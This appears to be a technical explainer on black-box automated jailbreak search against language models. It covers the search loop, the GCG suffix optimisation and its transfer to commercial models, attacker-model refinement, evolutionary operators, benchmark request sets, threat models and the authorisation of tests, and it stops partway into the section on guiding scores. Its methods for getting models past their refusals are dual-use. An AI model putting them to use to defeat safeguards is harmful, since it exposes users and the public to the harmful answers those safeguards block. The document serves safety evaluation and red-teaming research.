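# Black-box automated search for jailbreak prompts: methods and evaluation

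## What black-box jailbreak search is

Black-box jailbreak search uses an algorithm to find prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. The algorithm has access only to the model's outputs, not its internal workings. AI developers run these searches on their own models, and outside evaluators run them to check how well a model's safeguards work.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, that includes a good deal of objectionable material (Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). They then train it further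 to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse if asked directly.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and manual testing is still useful, but it is slow. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks from an exercise in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Perez, Huang and colleagues argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) that the cost of human writers limits both the number and the variety of tests. As a warning, they cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft admitted to a "critical oversight". Attackers can automate too, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops attack techniques and works with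 AI companies to defend against them before others use them.

### The search loop

Almost every method in this field runs the same loop, starting from a plainly worded harmful request that the target model should refuse. The target model is the language model under test, together with its settings and any filters around it.

1. Propose a candidate prompt, a new wording or framing of the harmful request.
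2. Send it to the target model and collect the response.
3. Give the response a number, the guiding score, which is higher the closer the response comes to fulfilling the harmful request.
4. Keep the candidate if its score compares well with earlier ones, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to the first step, using the kept candidates to decide what to try next, until a score passes a set threshold or the permitted calls run out.

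The methods differ mainly in steps 1 and 4. What they have in common is the goal, which Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) write down in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* as the search for the input with the highest expected reward. In slightly different notation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, s(q, y) \,\big]$$

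$q$ is the harmful request, and $x$ is a candidate prompt. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the candidates the search may use, such as all texts below a certain length. $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability distribution over the target model's responses to $x$, $y$ is one response drawn from it, and $s(q, y)$ is the guiding score of that response. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, and $x^*$ is the candidate with the highest average score.

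The average matters because the response is random. Suppose the score is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for anything else, and a certain candidate draws a harmful response three times in ten. Its expected score is 0.3, yet any single call returns 0 or 1. More generally, if $s(q, y)$ is a well-calibrated probability that response $y$ is harmful, Geisler and colleagues show that the expected score equals the probability that $x$ produces a harmful response at all. Nobody outside the model can compute that quantity directly. A search has to estimate it by drawing $n$ responses and averaging their scores,

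$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q, y_i),$$

which costs $n$ calls for one candidate. Many searches settle for $n = 1$ and accept the noise.

Apart from its purpose, this is an ordinary optimisation problem. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same formula for finding prompts that make a model better at arithmetic or classification. That formula averages over test questions with known right answers, whereas a jailbreak search usually works on one request at a time and has no answer key. Because the problems are so similar, jailbreak searches often use algorithms from general optimisation. Much of the difficulty in scoring their results comes from the lack of an answer key.

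### Scores, judges and budgets

An invented example fixes the remaining terms. A tester has ten harmful requests and a query budget of 20, meaning that the search may call the target model at most 20 times for each request. A small, cheap model supplies the guiding score, from 0 to 10, and the search stops early if a response scores 8 or more. Afterwards a trained person reads the highest-scoring response for each request and decides whether it is in fact harmful. That person is the final judge. (A judge, in general, is any person, rule or model that makes this decision.)

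| Request | Calls used | Best guiding score | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | harmful |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | harmful |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | not harmful |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | harmful |
| 5 | 14 | 8 | not harmful |
| 6 | 19 | 10 | harmful |
| 7 | 20 | 6 | harmful |
| 8 | 20 | 3 | not harmful |
| 9 | 20 | 2 | not harmful |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | not harmful |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the final judge finds that the attack succeeded. Here it is five out of ten, or 50%. If the tester had instead counted the requests whose guiding score reached 8, the rate would have been 60%, and three of the ten requests would have been misclassified. The search used 140 of its 200 permitted calls.

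The 50% depends on the whole test setup. A budget of 10 would have cut the search short on requests 4 and 6, and a different counting rule, such as one fresh response per request, might lower the figure again. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, rejects treating an ASR as a property of the attack method, since it also depends on the target model, the sample of requests, the judge and the settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on requests of a given kind under stated conditions. Ten requests give only a very rough estimate of that probability. Published tests tend to use more requests and larger budgets. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 100 harmful requests and allowed every query-based method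 up to 160 calls per request.

### Grades of access

How well the loop can work depends on what each call returns. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to calculate gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the output would change if each part of the input were changed slightly. The tester can therefore identify promising changes before trying any of them.

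Black-box access removes that help, but there are several grades of it.

The most informative black-box interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. A search can use these probabilities to measure progress that isn't visible in the text. For example, if a change of wording raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still refuse nearly every time, but the increase shows that the change helped. Probabilities also reduce noise, because the tester can get the chance of a given opening directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of responses.

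Commercial chatbots usually return only the full text of the response. The search must convert this text into a numerical score to guide it, so its success depends on how good that score is. The text also carries information that a number lacks. For example, a refusal may include a reason, which another language model can use to rewrite the prompt.

The least informative grade is a plain accept-or-block answer. Every blocked candidate gets the same score, so the search can't tell from a single answer per candidate which of two failures came closer. AISI reported in 2026 that fully automated search can still succeed on this feedback alone.

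Sources disagree on whether black-box access includes a model's output probabilities. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access to token probabilities as grey-box, as do Hong and colleagues and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). The US standards institute NIST (2025), writing about attacks on classifiers, counts as black-box both "score-based" attacks, which use the model's confidence values, and "decision-based" attacks, which get only the final label. Readers of a result labelled "black-box" therefore need to check what the interface returned.

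Outside evaluators seldom choose their level of access. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they are often restricted to black-box access and have days rather than weeks for testing. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough, because a tester cannot examine an input filter separately from the model behind it, and can show that failures exist but never that they are absent. By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, with the main advantage that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Both positions are sound because they concern different claims. A successful black-box attack is direct evidence of what someone with the same interface could obtain, but an unsuccessful one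 is much weaker evidence of safety, especially if the search budget was small.

### From model-written tests to black-box search

Perez and colleagues set the pattern for automated testing in 2022. One language model wrote test questions, the target model replied, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) picked out the offensive replies. They deliberately assumed no access to the target's gradients. Half a million questions written without feedback drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, a rate of 3.7%. They then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) addressed this repetition by adding a reward for variety, but it measured variety using the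 target model's internal representations of the prompts, which a strict black-box tester would not have.

These studies looked for bad replies of any kind. Zou and colleagues, in July 2023, aimed squarely at refusal, and did it with white-box access. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a string of tokens, 20 in their main experiments, to the end. It picks a target $t$, an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help, and tries to minimise the loss

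$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x),$$

where $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the response to prompt $x$ begins with $t$. The loss falls as that opening becomes more likely.

Tokens are discrete, so GCG cannot adjust them gradually, as it could the brightness of a pixel. Instead, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements. For each of the 20 positions, it estimates how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss and keeps the best 256. It then draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists, calculates the true loss for each, and makes the best swap. Over 500 rounds, it calculates the loss about 256,000 times, far more than a budget of 160 calls would allow. An older method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance each round. In tests of making the open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

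Zou and colleagues drew the most attention for showing that suffixes optimised on a few open models also worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have. Counting a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. White-box search on one model could therefore produce a black-box attack on another, though an unreliable one. Transfer got worse if the optimisation ran too long, apparently because the suffixes overfitted to the models they were optimised on.

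In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured GCG's ASR at 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion, with GPT-4o as judge. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from different developers. The runs also used less than a tenth of the loss calculations in the original experiments, so the 4.0% may be due as much to the shorter search as to the model. Another weakness is that GCG optimizes for a fixed opening phrase, which a model can produce without complying. Geisler and colleagues show a case in which the model gave the target opening with more than 60% probability and then continued harmlessly. When they replaced the fixed phrase with the expected score of sampled responses, the ASR on Llama 3 roughly doubled. White-box attacks have continued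 to improve, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed algorithms that outperform more than 30 earlier ones.

None of this is available to a tester who has only an interface. Purely black-box methods began to appear in late 2023. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes PAIR as using an attacker model to write a prompt and revise it based on the target's response. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes TAP as extending this idea to a tree, with several revisions at each step and an evaluator model to prune the poor ones. Other methods evolve a stock of existing prompts through small random changes. Nafi and colleagues compared four black-box methods on six target models and found that the strongest method varied by target model.

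Surveys classify these methods in various ways. Most fall into four families when grouped by how they choose the next candidate. Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by altering and combining the better-scoring members. Swarm algorithms move a group of candidates through the search space, pulling each towards the best positions found so far. In attacker-model refinement, a second language model rewrites the prompt using the results of earlier attempts. Repeated sampling, the simplest, draws many responses or lightly varied prompts and keeps any that succeed. It doesn't learn from earlier calls, so it is the baseline that the other three have to beat at the same query budget.

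## Defining the threat model and choosing the harmful requests

Before the first call, a tester has to decide what counts as success, which requests to test and what the attacker may do. Chouldechova and colleagues combine these decisions in a formal definition, the probabilistic threat model. Writing $c$ for the success criterion, to keep it apart from the guiding score $s$, the model is

$$\mathcal{M} = (c, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

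- The success criterion $c(q, y)$ is 1 if response $y$ to harmful request $q$ is truly undesirable, and 0 otherwise. It stands for an ideal ruling, such as experts might give after checking the response against a company's policy. Testers rarely have such a ruling for every response.
- The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of harmful requests that the tester wants to draw conclusions about, including how common each kind is.
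- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's access, query budget, knowledge and anything else that governs the attack.

If one response decides each request, the quantity of interest is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, c(q, y) = 1 \,\big],$$

where $y$ is the response that the attack obtains for $q$ under $\mathcal{C}$. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly. A test replaces the population with a list of $n$ requests and the ideal criterion with a judge, and uses the resulting ASR as its estimate. Chance aside, this figure can miss $\alpha$ because the list doesn't represent the population or because the judge disagrees with the criterion. A longer list reduces the error due to chance but cures neither problem. The criterion itself can also be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus",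 which is perfectly precise and has nothing to do with safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank is about to launch a customer chatbot and wants to know how easily people could misuse it for fraud.

Under the bank's criterion, a response is harmful if it gives specific, usable help with something the fraud policy forbids. Refusals, warnings and generalities don't count. For the goal distribution, staff sort six months of suspicious customer messages and find that 60% concern false loan documents, 30% concern evading identity checks and 10% concern scams on other customers. Under the conditions, the attacker has an ordinary customer account, can send one message per conversation, sees the full text of each reply and gets 50 calls per request. The bank's filters stay on, and the attacker can't change the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model).

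Now suppose the attack's true success probabilities for the three kinds of request are 10%, 20% and 40%. Then

$$\alpha = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.16.$$

A tester who took equal numbers of each kind would expect about 23% from the same chatbot and attack. Both figures are correct, but the 16% reflects the mix of misuse that the bank has already seen, while the 23% gives rare scam requests as much weight as the common kinds. Even the 16% leaves out attempts that nobody noticed, so the bank might reasonably add requests that its fraud team fears but hasn't yet seen.

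In the example, the rate for scams may be 40%, against 10% for false documents, only because the scam requests were milder, so the gap does not necessarily show a weakness on scams. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison makes sense if both groups of requests come from real traffic, because the difference then reflects how often the chatbot complies with each kind of request in actual use.

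### The common request sets

Few testers have six months of suspicious messages to draw on, so most use a published set of harmful requests. AdvBench appeared in 2023 alongside GCG, the white-box suffix attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) each present a set intended to improve on AdvBench.

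| Set | Harmful requests | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Written by a language model |
| HarmBench | 510 (400 text, 110 with images) | Written by hand, guided by four companies' usage policies |
| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a 2023 competition |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sources |

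The sets overlap, so good results on all four are not four independent pieces of evidence.

AdvBench has the best-documented faults. The original paper gives its size as 500 requests, but the released file has 520, as *SEMA* (2026) points out. The larger problem is repetition. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, nearly 5% of the set, so a model's handling of that one topic can move its ASR by almost five percentage points. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of every pair of requests. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% of its requests duplicated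 at 0.85.

Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording in both sets. Many requests contain openly malicious terms that a real attacker would avoid, so a refusal may show only that the model recognises alarming words. Another weakness of AdvBench is that the answers to many of its requests are easy to find elsewhere. One of HarmBench's developers searched Google for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found enough to fulfil half of them.

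Many tests use only 50 AdvBench requests, a subset chosen by the developers of PAIR, one of the first methods to use an attacker model. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used this subset and also cut HarmBench to 100 requests. Using fewer requests saves model calls but makes the result less precise. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate an average score to within about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence in the worst case. The same formula, $1.64\sqrt{0.25/n}$, gives 0.12 for 50 requests. Both figures assume that the requests are independent, and near-duplicates violate this assumption.

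HarmBench's developers tried to remove requests with common legitimate uses, such as writing encryption functions, which both security engineers and criminals need. The benchmark has 200 ordinary standalone requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, and 100 "contextual" requests, each with background material so specific that a search engine is little help. The same Google check on 20 of the contextual requests found none that it could fulfil. Papers that report results on HarmBench may use different subsets of these requests. *SEMA*, for example, leaves out the copyright and contextual ones. The choice of subset affects the measured success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues found to be considerably higher on contextual requests and relatively low on copyright requests.

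JailbreakBench's main addition is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests expose models that appear safe because they refuse almost everything. Llama 2 resisted most of the attacks that Chao and colleagues tried, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while the less cautious Vicuna refused 9%. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a few refusals are acceptable.

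For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that were distinct, that current models from the main developers refused, and that had factual answers a judge could check. This excluded questions like one in an earlier set that asked for a diagnosis from "these symptoms" without listing any. They warn that their set is too small to be a definitive measure of a model's robustness, and that it can go out of date when companies change their rules, as OpenAI had recently done by dropping a ban on military uses.

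### Requests that aren't harmful

A request belongs in the test only if answering it would meet the success criterion. This is a matter of content validity, the social science term for how well a test's items represent what the test claims to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. The set's creators had sent the requests to several models with no attack and counted 31% of them as successes on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. These rates could mean that the models were extremely unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful. The requests themselves suggest the second explanation. For example, one of the "adult content" requests asks how paid subscriptions on adult websites work.

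Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The requests were often questions about whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as writing campaign material for particular groups, without the details needed to do it. A model could therefore reply "yes, tell me more" without writing any forbidden material. The set's creators had nevertheless presented their attack success rates of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that OpenAI's ban was failing.

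Harmless requests in the test set can inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless, and a model answers those but always refuses the other 70. If the judge counts any answer as a success, the ASR is 30% before the attack begins.

Two simple checks catch most of this. The first is to send every request unchanged and report the baseline next to the attack's result. The second is to have two people compare each request with a dated copy of the policy and drop any they can't agree on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) combined model screening with human review in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from an industry consortium. They kept only requests that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, favoured those that most of the models handled safely, and had two reviewers make the final choice.

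### Fixed requests or written policies

Even a clean list covers only the harms that somebody thought to write down, and once it is public, developers can train their models to refuse those exact requests. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from policies instead. An attacker model receives a description of a class of forbidden content and generates requests within that class. The judge then checks whether each response breaks the policy. The paper uses the 14 categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which range from violent crime to election misinformation.

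Without a fixed list of harmful requests, a success rate alone is not very informative, because an attacker model could find one weakness and exploit it thousands of times. Hu and colleagues therefore measure three things.

Coverage is the share of policies for which the search finds enough distinct successes. With $P$ policies in one language,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\,[\,x_p > N\,],$$

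where $x_p$ is the number of sufficiently different successful prompts for policy $p$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. They set $N$ at 1,000 successes from 10,000 attempts, which makes the threshold a success rate of 10%.

Diversity is the average number of separate topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, counted by an algorithm that groups texts of similar meaning.

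Fidelity measures how closely the generated prompts resemble what real users write. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on real users' prompts, then divided the perplexity of those prompts by the perplexity of the generated ones. A higher ratio means the generated prompts are more realistic.

The table gives some of their results against Llama 3.1 8B.

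| Attacker model | Coverage | Average ASR | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64% | 21% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No extra training, told to avoid earlier topics | 57% | 16% | 225 | 0.474 |
| No extra training, steered towards users' wording | 57% | 13% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 93% | 56% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes chosen for variety and realism | 86% | 48% | 321 | 0.506 |

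Without training, any gain in variety or realism reduced coverage. Training on successes alone raised coverage sharply but produced fewer topics and less natural prompts. The last version beat the untrained attacker on every measure, though it had lower coverage than the version trained on successes alone. Both trained versions needed many extra responses to build their training data. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for unknown risks, diversity when collecting data for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often real users will get harmful answers.

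These ASRs are not comparable with those from a fixed list because they give the share of generated *prompts* that succeed, and a prompt counts as a success only if all five sampled responses break the policy. A more fundamental problem is that the attacker model chooses its own goals, whereas in the threat model the tester chooses $\mathcal{D}$ before the attack. One attack may therefore appear stronger than another because its goals were easier. Hu and colleagues went back to 200 HarmBench requests to compare their method with others. For most testers, policies are better for discovering gaps, and fixed requests are better for comparing attacks or model versions. A sensible way to combine them is to generate requests from the policy, review them by hand, and then freeze the list.

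### Search requests and held-out requests

A search has many settings, such as how many candidates to keep and how to instruct the attacker model. If testers tune these settings on the same requests they use to report the ASR, it will overstate how well the attack works on new requests. The risk is greatest for attacks that learn from many requests at once, including those that look for a single prompt that works for every request.

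The remedy is to tune on one set of requests and report results on another. HarmBench has an official split of 100 requests for tuning and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on test requests or on others with the same meaning. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings using about 15 development requests that they left out of the results. *SEMA* separates the two sets less strictly. It trained its attacker model on a random 80% of AdvBench but, unless otherwise noted, reports results on all 520 requests to match earlier work, so the attacker had already seen four-fifths of them.

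With AdvBench, even reporting on the other 20% would not be enough. A random split would put about 19 of the 24 bomb-making requests in the training part and five in the test part, so the attacker would be tested on requests much like those it had trained on. Testers should group near-duplicates before splitting and assign each whole group to one part.

### Freezing the target

The target model must also stay the same throughout, which means recording the exact model version, system prompt, filters, maximum response length and temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. These settings can affect the results as much as the attack does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length limit alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge matched phrases, and they standardised on 512 tokens. JailbreakBench uses 150 tokens and a temperature of 0, at which the model always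 picks the most likely token, while *SEMA* allows 300 to 1,000 tokens, depending on the model, at a temperature of 1. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the length effect comes from judge error, because extra text at the end should seldom turn a harmful response into a harmless one. Either way, results from tests with different limits are hard to compare.

Commercial services may not let a tester freeze anything. A provider can update a model without notice or withdraw it. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen models when a hosting company changed what it offered. The tester can log the date of every call and send the same small group of control requests at the start, middle and end of the test. A clear shift in the responses to those requests suggests that the model or its filters have changed.

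### Authorisation and storage

Attacking a model may breach its provider's terms of service, even when the purpose is to make the model safer. This is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. They also gave developers 14 days' notice and named a model in the results only if its licence allowed it. The bank in the example could approve a test of its own chatbot, but if another company supplies the underlying model, that company's permission matters too. Written authorisation should list the accounts, dates, categories of request and maximum number of calls, along with someone who can stop the test. Some categories need legal advice before testing begins. Maple and colleagues identify child sexual exploitation as the only hazard in their benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose.

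A successful test produces harmful responses and a record of the prompts that elicited them. Chao and colleagues publish theirs, after sharing them with leading AI companies. They argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines can supply most of the information, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. MLCommons, by contrast, withholds prompts, templates and code, because they could help attackers and because developers could train against them without making their models safer in general. It keeps the prompts, responses, settings and scoring records in secure storage, where authorised auditors can check them.

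How to handle the responses depends partly on the requests. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the responses would create no new danger. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a good share of requests for which a model could give more help than a search engine. Those requests are closer to what developers most need to prevent, but publishing the responses can't be justified by saying that the information is already available. For such requests, it is safer to restrict access to the raw responses, set a date for deleting them, and publish only totals and broad categories.

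## Choosing what to vary and how to score each attempt

After choosing the harmful requests and the target model, the tester must decide which parts of a candidate prompt the search may change and how to score each response. The first choice determines which prompts the search can reach, and the second determines how much information each call provides to guide it.

### Search spaces

The sizes in this table are illustrative.

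| What the search varies | Size | Readable? | Typical neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters or tokens | About $10^{90}$ (20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000) | Rarely | One token swapped |
| Whole sentences | No fixed limit | Usually | One word replaced or one sentence reworded |
| Templates | 1,000 (ten versions of each of three parts) | Yes | One part exchanged |
| Strategy categories | 1,679,616 (one of six options in each of eight categories) | Usually | One option changed |
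| Dialogues | 2,187 (three possible messages at each of seven turns) | Yes | One message changed |
| Programs that generate prompts | 168,420 (chains of one to four steps from a list of 20) | The program is, but its prompts may not be | One step or setting changed |

A token-level search can reach almost any short text, but nearly all of its candidates are gibberish. Each 20-token string has about 640,000 neighbours, so a budget of 160 calls would cover 0.025% of them, and the search has no gradients to pick out the promising ones. Sun and Karafili also point out in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models* that the results are easy to spot with a filter for high-perplexity text. Searching over sentences keeps the text readable, but most rewrites need an extra call to a helper model, and the meaning can drift from the harmful request.

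It is also harder to say which prompts are neighbours, because two prompts can share most of their words and ask for opposite things. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared two measures of distance on 3,139 prompts from earlier searches. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other uses a model that judges whether each prompt implies the other. Shelar and Desell then grouped the prompts by linking close neighbours into chains. With embeddings, 1.7% of the grouped prompts ended up among prompts on a different topic. With the implication model, 80.6% did, because one group absorbed nearly everything. Neither measure shows that the target model will treat two prompts alike. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models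 Through Speciation* (2026), gave 30% of the weight in its distance measure to differences between the responses, but this requires calling the target model before the distance can be calculated.

Templates and strategy categories shrink the search space by building in what people already know. Sun and Karafili divide each prompt into an opening text, a template containing the request, and a closing text, and their search can exchange whole parts between prompts. It can also change individual words, so their full space is much larger than the 1,000 in the table. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Obscure but Effective*, represent a candidate as one choice from each of eight lists, which a generator turns into text. One of their search steps moves to nearby positions in each list, which helps only if adjacent options have similar effects. That is unlikely if the order of the list is arbitrary.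 *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) combines every starting prompt with each of 912 strategies, so 100 prompts would produce 91,200 candidates. None of these searches is likely to find a weakness far from anything on its lists.

In a dialogue, success depends on a sequence of decisions, such as when to retry, change direction or stop (*MT-JailBench*, 2026). Trying three messages at each turn, along every branch of a seven-turn conversation, takes 3,279 calls. Changing the first message can alter every later response, while changing the last leaves the rest of the conversation intact. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports that a search without pruning can explore many invalid or low-quality conversations.

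A few lines of code can make a change that would take many word-by-word edits. *h4rm3l* (2024) represents attacks as chains of text transformations. Its searches did significantly worse with two general-purpose building blocks than with a library that also included specialised ones written by people. The main drawback of searching over programs is that random changes usually break them. EvoJail, the method in *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write and modify the programs, then tests each one and sends faulty ones back for repair. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), which covers ordinary tasks rather than jailbreaks, uses programs that edit a prompt. It makes ten neighbours for each position setting in the best program. A small model trained on earlier results predicts their scores, so the search doesn't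 have to test every neighbour on the target model.

### Variation operators

A variation operator makes a new candidate from old ones. The harmless prompt "Suggest a quick dinner for two" can illustrate the main kinds.

- Substitution replaces single words, giving "Suggest an easy dinner for two."
- Paraphrase rewords the whole prompt, perhaps as "What could two people cook in a hurry?"
- Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back, which might give "Propose a fast evening meal for two people."
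- Crossover combines two parents. Given "Plan a cheap picnic" as the second, a language model might write "Suggest a quick, cheap picnic for two." Cutting and splicing the two texts at random would usually produce broken sentences.

*ToxSearch*, by Shelar and Desell, has the most detailed comparison of operators. It uses evolutionary search to find prompts that draw toxic responses. Versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters wrote the prompts and answered them. Each of ten runs started from the same 100 questions and lasted 50 generations, or rounds of making and scoring new prompts. The target model answered each prompt once, and Google's Perspective API rated the response's toxicity from 0 to 1. A new prompt counted as elite if its score was at least 70% of the best so far.

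| Operator | Invalid prompts | Elite, of all attempts | Elite, without invalid prompts and duplicates | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with the ten best prompts as examples | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | −0.18 |
| Antonym replacement | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | −0.06 |
| Synonym replacement | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | −0.06 |
| Filling in a hidden word | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | −0.06 |
| Negation | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% | −0.07 |
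| Back-translation | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% | −0.08 |
| Adding a harmful concept | 39.3% | 4.1% | 6.7% | −0.06 |
| Spelling and typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% | −0.07 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | −0.07 |
| Change of style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% | −0.07 |
| Crossover by blending two prompts | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% | −0.06 |
| Crossover by joining similar sentences | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | −0.06 |

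Every operator lowered the score on average, but the edits can still be useful because a search needs only occasional improvements. Some of the drop is expected, since a prompt may have become a parent partly because of one lucky response. The −0.18 for rewriting from examples looks worse than it is because Shelar and Desell compared those prompts with the best of their ten examples, while they compared other mutations with their one parent and crossovers with the average of their two parents.

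Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits make the best use of a limited budget. Their evidence is mainly that such edits waste fewer attempts. Of 66 pairs of operators, 34 differed significantly in how many invalid prompts they produced, but only one pair differed significantly in the share of all attempts that became elite. Invalid prompts include those the attacker model refused to write, so a more compliant model could change the ranking. Shelar and Desell also credit the sentence-joining crossover with the highest elite rate after excluding invalid prompts and duplicates, but rewriting from examples is well ahead in their own table. All these results concern toxicity on one small model, so they are a weak guide to which operators would work best for, say, fraud requests on a commercial chatbot.

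More operators aren't necessarily better. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, trained a small neural network to choose which rewrite to apply next. It did worse with ten rewrites than with five, probably because it had to spread the same number of trials over more options. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), success on the strictest measure peaked at 90% with four operators and was 80% with eight. Even a single operator can be effective. When *ForgeDAN* (2025) used only synonym substitution instead of its full set, the ASR was still between 56% and 98%, depending on the target model. Combining mutation with crossover seems to help. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), a search that made five new prompts by each method per round reduced refusals faster than one that made ten by either method alone.

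### Guiding scores

The guiding score that takes the least compute checks the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". It needs no second model, but it is binary and counts an evasive or irrelevant answer as a success.

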